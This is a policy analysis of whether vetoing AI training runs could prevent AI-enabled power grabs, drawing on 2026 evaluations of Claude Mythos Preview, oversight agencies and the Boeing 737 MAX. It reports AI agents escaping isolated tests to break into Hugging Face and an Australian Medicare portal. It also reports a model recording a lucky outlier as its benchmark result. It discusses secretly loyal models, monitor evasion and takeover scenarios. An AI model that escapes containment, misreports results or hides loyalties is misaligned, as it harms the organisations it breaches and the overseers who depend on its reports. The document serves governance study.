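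The version of the bill that a House committee approved in March gave the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, fairly criticizes the bill's "periodic" inspections, because a company that knows the date can move chips in or out beforehand. Rehman says she has no legal training, but her criticism fits how challenge inspections work, which come at short notice for the same reason.

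Location checks would help a government enforce a training veto if a company secretly moved chips abroad, but not in the more likely case that it openly built a large data centre in the Gulf, because the chips' location would already be known.

### Moving a model and moving a data centre

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file. Copying it over a connection that carries 10 gigabits per second would take about 13 minutes. A gigawatt data centre takes years to build and needs power plants, transmission lines and several hundred thousand chips that only a few companies can supply.

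A government that wants to prevent its companies from training abroad therefore has years of warning while they build, but the warning is useful only if the government acts during those years. Once a company has a large foreign site, it can move a planned run there quickly. If the training text were 15 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) at four bytes each, it would total 60 terabytes and take about 13 hours to send over the same connection.

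A run in progress would be even easier to move. Developers regularly save a copy of the unfinished model so that they can resume after a fault. The copy includes extra information for each parameter and might come to ten terabytes, which would take a little over two hours to transfer. If an agency ordered a company to stop a run in Texas, the company could send the latest copy to Abu Dhabi that afternoon and continue there. A veto that covers runs in progress would need to forbid this transfer specifically, and an inspector would have to be on site to prevent it.

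### When relocation is an escape

The Chinese developers in Malaysia got round an American chip rule, but this put them under the authority of more governments. Malaysia could now inspect the computers, and its trade minister has said that data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Washington could cut off the chip supply, and Beijing still had authority over the companies and most of their engineers. Any of the three governments could have stopped a large training run if it had wanted to and had known about it in time. For several years none did, mainly because renting chips appeared to be legal.

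An American company that trained its models in the Gulf to avoid needing a permit at home would likewise exchange one government's veto for another's. The new host might be less cautious about safety, but it would have its own reasons to intervene. A ruler who let a foreign company train a model capable of seizing power would probably want a copy of it or a share in its use, and his soldiers could take over the building. An agency in Washington can refuse a permit but is unlikely to demand a share in the model, so moving to the Gulf has a serious drawback for a chief executive who wants power for himself.

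A company can escape its home country's veto by training abroad if it already has enough chips there, the host government supports the run or does not care, and the veto covers only runs on the home country's territory. The last condition is the easiest to change. If the veto applied to a company and everything it controls worldwide, an American developer would gain little by moving a run to Abu Dhabi, as long as its leaders needed to keep living and doing business in the United States.

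A veto would not stop company leaders who were ready to leave the United States for good. They could break the law from abroad and still use the finished model against people in the United States, since hacking and political persuasion work over the internet. Washington could refuse them new chips and freeze their American assets, but the chips they already had would keep working for several years, far longer than a training run takes.

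## Claude Mythos Preview: power from a model already trained

If the host government refused every new training run, and the companies obeyed both at home and abroad, they would still own the models they had already trained and the chips to run them. Claude Mythos Preview is a good case for judging how much power that would leave them, because several outside groups have tested it and Anthropic had almost exclusive access to it for a while. Anthropic's staff used the model for six weeks before the company announced it and gave it to selected partners instead of releasing it to the public.

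### Who had the model, and when

Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, according to its *System Card* (2026), a report on the company's tests of the model. Early results in training had suggested that the model would be unusually capable, so Anthropic first reviewed its behaviour for 24 hours, which it had not done with any earlier model. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, in which other organisations use Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in important software. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and Anthropic gave access to more than 40 further organisations. On 2 June it announced about 150 more, based in over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

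The terms restrict partners to cybersecurity work. Anthropic also had an internal "helpful only" version without any safeguards, which it used to measure how much the model could help someone make biological weapons. Employees therefore had the widest access, and no government official had to approve the internal use.

This was a mild case of exclusive access, one of the three risk factors in Forethought's account of AI-enabled coups. Anthropic's access was not fully exclusive, since government organisations and other outside groups tested the model. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* also mentions reports from early June that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Anthropic chose to end the exclusivity, but a leader with worse intentions could have kept quiet about the model for longer.

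### What outsiders measured

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the test that comes closest to a real attack. It built a simulated company network called The Last Ones and told the model to take it over, a task that requires 32 steps and that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No earlier model had finished, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

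AISI then tested a newer version of the same model, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With so few attempts, the increase from three to six could be luck. But the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulation focused on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done, so a real improvement is more likely.

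Both simulations were easier than most real targets. The model started with access to the network, which nobody was defending, and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but that these tests don't show how it would do against well-defended ones.

METR, a research non-profit, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Length is how long the task takes a skilled human, and the model itself may need much less time. METR runs the model six times on each task, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve relating success to length. When METR added Mythos Preview on 8 May, it estimated a time horizon above 16 hours, but its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements in that range are unreliable.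 Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The choice of statistical method also matters more when few tasks are hard enough to challenge the model. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake lowered recent models' estimated time horizons by up to 20%.

A 16-hour horizon doesn't mean the model can do everything an employee can do in two working days. METR compares models with skilled people who are new to a project, using tasks with clear goals that a computer can score. It finds that AI agents do worse on messier work. Seizing power is very messy because it depends on how soldiers, judges and officials react.

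Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. Most of the gain is in exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. The evidence on finding flaws is mixed. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic was giving partners up to $100 million in credits, so people were also searching much harder. In curl, heavily audited open-source software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

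### What Anthropic reports about its own research

Nearly all the evidence about how much a company gains from using its models internally comes from the company itself. In April Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not reached the automated research threshold in its safety policy, which is roughly the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. Because the model had already beaten most of the automated tests that used to settle this question, the judgement rested mainly on the impressions of one senior Anthropic official, who talked to staff and watched how they worked. Anthropic also surveyed 18 employees. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic suspected that further discussion would have lowered these numbers, but it was still less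 confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

Its later figures are also self-reported. In September Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February, with people still supervising. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It also counts about 30,000 agents running at the same time, each a copy of a model working on its own task. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its research speed, though its August Risk Report describes internal research as significantly faster because of AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

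The first and last of these figures are easier to reconcile than they look. If 26% of the work took no time and the other 74% took as long as before, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Researchers also have to wait for experiments to finish on a limited number of chips, and adding agents doesn't shorten the wait. Anthropic expects that doubling the number of researchers, or each one's output, would fall well short of doubling the rate of progress.

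Anthropic has reasons both to overstate and to understate how much AI contributes to its work. A high share of AI-led work impresses investors, but a doubling of research speed would cross a threshold in its own safety policy. Outsiders can't check the figures against the underlying work.

### How many copies the training machines can run

The cluster that needed about a month for a 10^26 FLOP run has 100,000 chips, each with a theoretical speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. Chips generally run a model less efficiently than they train one, because they produce text one token at a time and spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. The calculation below assumes that this cluster runs the model at 10% of its theoretical speed.

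1. 100,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 10% = 10^19 useful FLOP per second.
2. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter.
3. 10^19 ÷ (2 × 10^11) = 50 million tokens per second.
4. If each agent writes 50 tokens per second, the cluster can run a million agents at once.

So the machines that trained the model can run about a million copies of it as soon as training ends. Companies seldom publish these numbers for their best models, so the low and high values below are only illustrative. Each row changes only one assumption.

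| Assumption | Value used | Unfavourable value | Favourable value | Agents at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips available | 100,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 to 10 million |
| Share of theoretical speed | 10% | 5% | 30% | 500,000 to 3 million |
| FLOP per token | 2 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^10 | 100,000 to 5 million |
| Tokens per second for each agent | 50 | 100 | 10 | 500,000 to 5 million |

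Errors in efficiency and FLOP per token multiply, so the estimate ranges from 50,000 agents with the unfavourable values for both to 15 million with the favourable ones. The calculation also ignores the text that agents read. Software can store the results for text the model has already processed, but if agents read four new tokens for every one they write, the total could fall by up to a factor of five.

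The last row of the table matters least because it only shows how the same total output could be split among fewer fast agents or more slow ones. The total is 50 million tokens per second, or 4.3 trillion a day. Leading models are trained on around 15 trillion tokens of text, according to Caputo (2025) in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. This cluster could write that much in three and a half days.

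Davidson and colleagues assume 10,000 times as much useful computation in their estimate of the number of copies in 2030. Each agent in the calculation above uses 10^13 FLOP per second, the bottom of the range they give for the human brain. An agent can use that much computation without being as good as a person, and Mythos Preview is not as good as a person.

Anthropic's 30,000 agents are 3% of a million, and on these assumptions they would need only 3,000 chips. A company uses most of its chips for customers and training, and it may not have useful work for many more agents. If its leader wanted ten times as many, or 300,000, they would need 30,000 chips, which a company with a million chips could probably set aside without any customer noticing.

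A million agents aren't equivalent to a million workers, though. As METR points out, solving a thousand one-hour maths problems is not the same as completing a thousand-hour task. Extra copies help most with work that splits into independent pieces, such as searching software for flaws or writing individually to millions of voters, and help little when each step depends on the last. They also allow repeated attempts, so if each attack has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. But attempts against a defended network would not be independent, since the first failure might alert the defenders.

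The number of people needed to direct the work matters as much as the number of copies. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a scenario from a June 2026 Anthropic paper in which people still set the direction of research and a company of 100 does the work of 100,000. Anthropic presented this as a possible economic future, but a company that small would also have very few potential whistleblowers.

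### Making a finished model more capable

A model's abilities can still improve after a ban on large training runs begins, for example through post-training. In reinforcement learning, a common post-training method, the model attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check, and training adjusts its parameters to make successful approaches more likely. If one round takes 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, the cluster above could finish it in about seven hours at 40% efficiency.

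Mythos Preview improved between versions. Epoch AI found an early internal version about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at cybersecurity, while the version that partners received in April was much stronger. METR's result is for the early version. Anthropic hasn't said how much computation separated the two, so it is unclear whether any compute threshold would have applied to the difference. An agency that approved the early version might have thought its approval covered the later one too. AISI similarly concluded from its second test that "notable capability jumps do not always require new model releases."

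A law could count every later round of training towards the original total. For a model already above the threshold, the agency would then have to approve each adjustment, including urgent safety fixes.

A model can reason for longer without further training. Before it answers, it writes out intermediate steps, checks them and tries other approaches. This uses more computing power at inference but leaves the parameters unchanged, so there is no training run to license. AISI capped its shorter tests at 2.5 million tokens because recent models otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. In its network simulations, models could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. The cluster described above can generate that many tokens in two seconds.

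Caputo argues that most AI rules assume capability comes from the main training run, also called pretraining. Writing in January 2025, he thought the gains from larger runs might be running out, though he acknowledged that others disagreed. His argument against relying on thresholds holds even if larger runs still improve models, because reasoning adds further gains.

A compute threshold also doesn't account for how many copies a company can run. Suppose two companies own identical models trained with 10^26 FLOP, but one has 1,000 chips and the other has a million. On the assumptions above, the first can run 10,000 agents and the second 10 million, yet their training permits would look the same.

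Hidden loyalties also depend little on training size, but a secretly loyal model has to reach other institutions to give anyone power. Project Glasswing shows how quickly a trusted model can reach them. Many partners now use Mythos Preview to write repairs for their software, and Anthropic estimates that for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Nothing suggests that Mythos Preview has a hidden loyalty. Anthropic studied the model's internal workings for signs of deception and published what it found, but a leader who planted a loyalty would also be in charge of the people looking for it. Partners can protect themselves by reviewing each repair before installing it, ideally with both their own engineers and another company's model.

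### Whether today's models are too weak to matter

A defender of the training veto could accept all this and reply that existing models aren't good enough to seize power with, however many copies a company runs. If a power grab needs much better AI, it needs new training, so a veto imposed now would still stop it.

There is good evidence for the reply. Davidson and colleagues describe scenarios involving systems that surpass the best human experts, and Mythos Preview does not surpass them. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders. Anthropic's staff found the model weak at managing ambiguous, week-long work, and most of a plot would be work of that kind. In one episode that Anthropic published, a user asked the model to speed up some code. It ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as its new best result. A chief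 executive who replaced his researchers with such a system would have to check its work constantly.

The opposing evidence is mostly about how fast models are improving. AISI estimated in February that the length of cybersecurity tasks models can reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. Using METR's data, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks generally. Some of that progress came from new training runs, which a veto would stop, and some came from better post-training and longer reasoning, which it might not stop. None of these sources separates the two. The tests also understate what the models can do because of the token cap, and they have run out of tasks that are hard enough.

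Companies now also have a model that Epoch AI rates modestly better at cybersecurity than Mythos Preview, Mythos 5. Real organisations are vulnerable too. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation that was supposed to be isolated. A plotter may not need superhuman AI for the early stages of seizing power, when he is only trying to learn his opponents' secrets or sway an election.

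The reply also assumes that a veto could start now, although Congress is unlikely to enact one before January 2029. At AISI's trend of one doubling every 4.2 months, two years would bring about a 50-fold increase. AISI warns that its trend is not a prediction, and progress could slow well before then. Even so, companies subject to a veto starting in 2029 would already own much better models than Mythos Preview.

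So the reply is probably right about Mythos Preview, but it gets weaker with each generation of models that companies train before the veto begins. A veto, like the Sanders–Casar pause, could also prolong the time that only the leader has a model of this class. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, but that forecast assumed rivals could train them.

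### Approving internal deployment

One remedy is to require approval before a company uses a model internally, as well as before it trains one. Officials could then test the finished model, but testing takes longer than Anthropic's 24 hours. METR says one of its time horizon evaluations typically takes at least one to two weeks, and a search for hidden loyalties would presumably take longer.

But testing before use isn't enough. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, notes that, according to Anthropic's documents, the most worrying behaviour appeared only after the 24-hour review, while staff were using the model under monitoring. According to IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. An agency would do better to approve internal use in stages, starting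 with a small group of users whose work it can inspect, and to reassess whenever the company replaces the model with a stronger version.

The law would also have to define internal deployment, which is difficult because a company has to run a model to train it. Reinforcement learning consists largely of the model attempting tasks, and developers test saved versions throughout. A sensible definition might cover any use of a model for work other than developing and testing that model. But companies use their models heavily for AI research, and a company that wanted to avoid review would claim that most of this research was part of developing the current model.

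Secret internal use would be at least as hard to detect as a secret training run, since 3,000 chips could be enough to run 30,000 agents. The Cairo Review's article lists four triggers that could push Washington towards state control of AI companies. One is loss of visibility, where officials learn of a capability jump too late or can't evaluate it themselves. A leader who hid a model would therefore risk state control of his company as well as a fine, though he might accept that risk if he expected to seize power quickly.

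Unlike a training permit, approval could include conditions on who uses the model. The agency could require the company to name everyone with access to a version without safeguards, to keep logs that no single executive can delete, and to give an independent tester the same version on the same day. The company's leaders could still use a powerful model before the public did, but someone outside the company would know what it could do. The testing condition would have been easy to meet for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was already giving to government testers.

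### Limiting inference capacity

A cap on inference would directly limit the number of copies, and the licensed chips that Petrie and colleagues propose might eventually enforce such a cap. But on the assumptions above, 10,000 agents need only 1,000 chips, so a cap low enough to prevent a company from running a large AI workforce would also prevent it from serving its customers. The cap would therefore have to apply only to the company's own use. The company could then disguise its agents as those of a customer, perhaps an affiliate or a friendly contractor.

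To catch this, officials would need some information about how customers use the models. Caputo suggests monitoring inference compute, but he also credits the older, training-based rules with putting the burden on a few large companies rather than on users. A regulator could intrude less by looking only at accounts that use as much computing capacity as a large AI workforce would need, say 1,000 chips or more, and asking who owns those accounts.

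Better software would gradually loosen any cap fixed in FLOP. If the next model needed a tenth as much computation per token, the same chips could run ten times as many agents, and the agency would have to lower the cap after each such improvement. A cap on tokens would avoid this problem, but the company reports its own token count, and a token from a better model can do more.

A cap would do most against plans that need many copies of a model, such as replacing a company's researchers or running a persuasion campaign aimed at millions of people. It would do little against plans that need only a few copies. In AISI's simulation, one agent running at a time took over the network, and a leader who wants a model to be secretly loyal needs to change only one set of weights.

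## What governments learned from the AI incidents of 2026, and when

An agency would know little about a company's internal use of a model beyond what the company told it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents repeatedly got into other organisations' computers during its own tests. When OpenAI, its victims and governments each found out is a good measure of how much outsiders can see. The incidents were not power grabs, and nobody at the company gained power from them. California, which is suing OpenAI, accuses it of carelessness and of misleading the public, but not of ordering the attacks.

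### Two break-ins

The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. Hugging Face therefore knew about the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. OpenAI later admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

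An earlier incident took much longer to come out. On 18 June, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. In that time, the cluster of 100,000 chips used in earlier examples could have completed almost three training runs of 10^26 FLOP.

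Part of the 84-day delay occurred because OpenAI did not know what its agents had done, but 10 to 40 of those days passed after it found out. Better monitoring would shorten only the first part. In a planned power grab, the company's leaders would know what they were doing from the start, and the government would be waiting for them to disclose it.

Both incidents were also easier to detect than a secret training run, because the agents had entered someone else's computers, and the owner had a chance of noticing.

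### California's count

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September, served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November. According to his office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered the office's detailed questions about the incidents. The state says OpenAI had disclosed only 28 of them, Focal News reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026). If both numbers are right, about two-thirds were not public.

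| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When outsiders knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | The government on 10 September |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face by 16 July |
| At least 80 losses of control, in California's account | Mostly not public | Mostly not public | 28 before the lawsuit; the total on 16 November |

No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI told NPR that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found, and that it has worked constructively with the attorney general. The total number of incidents is still fairly strong evidence, because it comes from an admission and OpenAI had no reason to exaggerate. But outsiders don't have the details, so they can't tell how serious the incidents were. Some may have been brief and harmless.

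CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the state's description of what its subpoenas produced: public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. Attorney General Rob Bonta can now ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over more. Few AI regulators have a comparable power, but a lawsuit takes months or years, so a large training run, which takes weeks, could finish before the case ends.

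California's AI transparency act, which requires companies to report critical safety incidents, may not have covered these break-ins. The act counts a loss of control if it causes death or injury, and its other categories mostly concern catastrophic risk. Bonta's office describes its claims as public nuisance and unfair competition, much older areas of law. The EU's voluntary code of practice for AI companies, which OpenAI has signed, is stricter. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. But the code applies the AI Act's duties to models on the EU market, so it is unclear whether a company must report what an experimental model does.

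In September Bonta and attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to set up government-led investigations of AI incidents, with direct access to companies' books and records. This would help an agency with a training veto more than another reporting duty would, because investigators could read the records without having to guess which questions to ask.

### The inspectors

The Commerce Department centre that tests AI for the US government, which the Trahan–Obernolte draft would put into law, changed its name in autumn 2026 to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. That would pay for 33 specialists at $300,000 a year each, including equipment.

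CAISSI also lacks a permanent head. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute now runs it too. AP reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its safety research, and that two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will shape the centre's findings, while others think closer ties to the president could bring it more money. The critics' argument is stronger for a training veto, because a company with friends in the White House would then also have them in the agency that reviews its models.

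CAISI can't compel a company to do anything. It tests what companies share voluntarily, and in September the White House had still not published its framework for that testing, a month after finishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In June a House committee approved Obernolte's separate bill to give the centre a basis in law, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The bill mainly covers the centre's existence and funding.

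The UK's AI Security Institute has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISSI's. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, and its tests of Mythos Preview are among the best outside evidence about any frontier model. It has no legal powers over developers either. Companies give it access because they find its work useful or because refusing would look bad, and they can withdraw that access.

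The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest powers. The Commission's full powers over the largest models began in August 2026, and it has sent its first binding requests for information. Unlike with an ordinary letter, the Commission can fine a company that gives an incomplete or misleading answer. It can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. In 2025 the AI Office had more than 125 staff, but they also handled policy, research and the rest of the AI Act.

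| Inspector | Money and staff | What it can compel | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US centre (CAISSI) | $10 million a year; no permanent head | Nothing | Sees only what companies share |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million a year; over 100 technical staff in 2025 | Nothing | Sees only what companies share |
| EU AI Office | Over 125 staff in 2025, for all its work | Answers, documents, access to models, withdrawal from the market | Models never sold in the EU |
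| California attorney general | A general law enforcement office | Documents by subpoena; changes by court order | Usually acts after harm |

Most of the leading companies have their headquarters and largest data centres in the United States, so the American government would exercise the veto. Its inspectors are weaker than those of Britain or the EU. It could quickly hire more, because the country has plenty of specialists, but it would also need a law to let them into the companies. Britain and the EU could lend their expertise, but a European official has no right to enter a data centre in Texas, even with a binding request.

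California's experience illustrates another weakness of information requests. They uncover only facts that the company has recorded and that officials know to ask about. A chief executive could conceal a project by keeping it out of the documents that lawyers search.

### Outside evaluators inside OpenAI

Private evaluators who work inside the companies could fill some of this gap. Two researchers from METR and one from another non-profit investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. They had two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Many companies also rely mainly on AI to monitor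 the models they are testing, according to METR's testimony to Congress, reported by CyberScoop. An inspector who uses AI to check AI monitors needs some way to tell whether both are making the same mistake.

On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators access similar to an employee's. OpenAI announced the first agreements on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI linked them to its commitments under the White House accord on AI safety.

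Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert control measures during training, testing and internal use. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in December, reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to judge whether its models deceive or manipulate. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will monitor training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

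OpenAI chose to invite serious groups, but it gave them much narrower access than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another safety research group, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read Slack, where staff message each other, and that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees at all. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, its team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to report the chief executive would be unlikely to do it that way. OpenAI says that evaluators can ask to speak to others, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

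Transluce has published the terms of its pilot with OpenAI in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access. Transluce takes no payment and will report publicly which requests OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, the models that matter most for a power grab. Its full report, including those results, will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

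That last term is the most useful one against a chief executive, because an unredacted report bypasses his staff and reaches the directors, who can dismiss him. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days after most of the employees threatened to leave. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but the company could not run without its staff. If AI systems did most of the work, a board might find it easier to replace a chief executive, provided the systems obeyed the board.

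Apollo's agreement also bars its team from publishing something an employee told them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. A government inspector could use the same rule, since a company's refusal to confirm many things about one project would show the inspector where to look.

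The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The evaluations could also miss a model that is secretly loyal to the chief executive. Apollo will test whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, but such a model would be doing what one developer intended. The tests might still catch it if it hid its loyalty from the rest of the staff.

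Employees remain the other source of information. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on the METR investigation, apparently over how they shared information with outside collaborators. All three now say the new terms make it easy for the company to hide things, according to thezvi. OpenAI may have had good grounds for the dismissals, but they are still likely to make colleagues more reluctant to share what they know.

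Evaluators have had better access than this when companies chose to give it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several companies shared their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told METR how they used and monitored AI. METR then wrote each company a private report, and the company approved which non-public information could appear in the public one. METR assessed companies rather than single models, which suits the problem of internal use. This was months before the July attack, which came from experimental versions of OpenAI's models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught that incident, because it arose earlier in development.

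### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, and to empower an internal team to check whether the monitoring works. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" is to check it too (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). An independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports.

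The companies set dates at a meeting with administration officials on 3 December, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for controlling what their models can access. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

Kumari, in *US AI accord*, points out that no government auditor takes part and that the signatories have not agreed on a common method of testing. Each company therefore picks its own auditor and has considerable influence over how it is tested. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells such audits, so she has an interest in the answer, but the question is fair. The accord names nobody to do this, and a company that missed the December date would face embarrassment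 but no penalty.

The accord could still help a future veto. Internal teams and audit records would give a later agency something to inspect, and a company that had audited its models for a year would find it harder to claim that inspection was impossible. But the monitoring only tests whether models behave as the company intends. Only the board committee could examine the company's leaders, and its independence varies by company. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors.

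OpenAI proposed a mandatory version in its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, which would require CAISI, as the centre was then called, to evaluate frontier models before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) went through the blueprint line by line and found that CAISI could not block a release, and that the company could go ahead if the evaluation was late. With a budget of $10 million, CAISI would often be late. Anthropic proposed a stronger system the same month, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in which the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests. The FAA has had this power over aircraft for decades, and its experience with one Boeing model shows how an agency with a veto can still approve something it should have blocked.

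### The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

No one can sell a new airliner in the United States until the FAA has certified the design. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing chose and managed the roughly 1,500 employees who did this work, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them.

The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the nose was too high. It could act on a single sensor's reading. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a faulty reading set off the software on a Lion Air flight, and 189 people died. On 10 March 2019 the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157.

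A June 2020 report on the certification by the Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had first presented MCAS as a minor change, then made it much more powerful during development. FAA flight test staff knew of the revision, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not. An international panel of aviation authorities had already found in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

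The House Transportation Committee's final report, in September 2020, covered the Boeing employees who were supposed to act for the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and considered the result catastrophic. Four of the employees representing the FAA knew about this, and none of them told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

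Regulators sometimes know about a danger and still don't stop it. After the Lion Air crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the Boeing 737 MAX fleet could suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the Ethiopian crash, and other countries followed. The FAA had worked closely with Boeing for years, unlike those regulators, and did not ground the plane until 13 March.

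Boeing admitted in January 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. Prosecutors charged only one employee over the deception, who was acquitted in 2022. So even after 346 deaths and several public inquiries, it was hard to apply the personal penalties meant to deter executives and engineers.

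Congress changed the system in December 2020 but did not abolish delegation. The FAA now approves the individual employees who act for it and assigns its own advisers to them. Managers who interfere with these employees' work face civil penalties, and manufacturers' employees have stronger whistleblower protection. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS, and the FAA must review the assumptions behind critical design features before it delegates the checking. In February 2024 an expert panel set up by the same law found that Boeing's new structure reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still affect the pay of the employees who act for the FAA.

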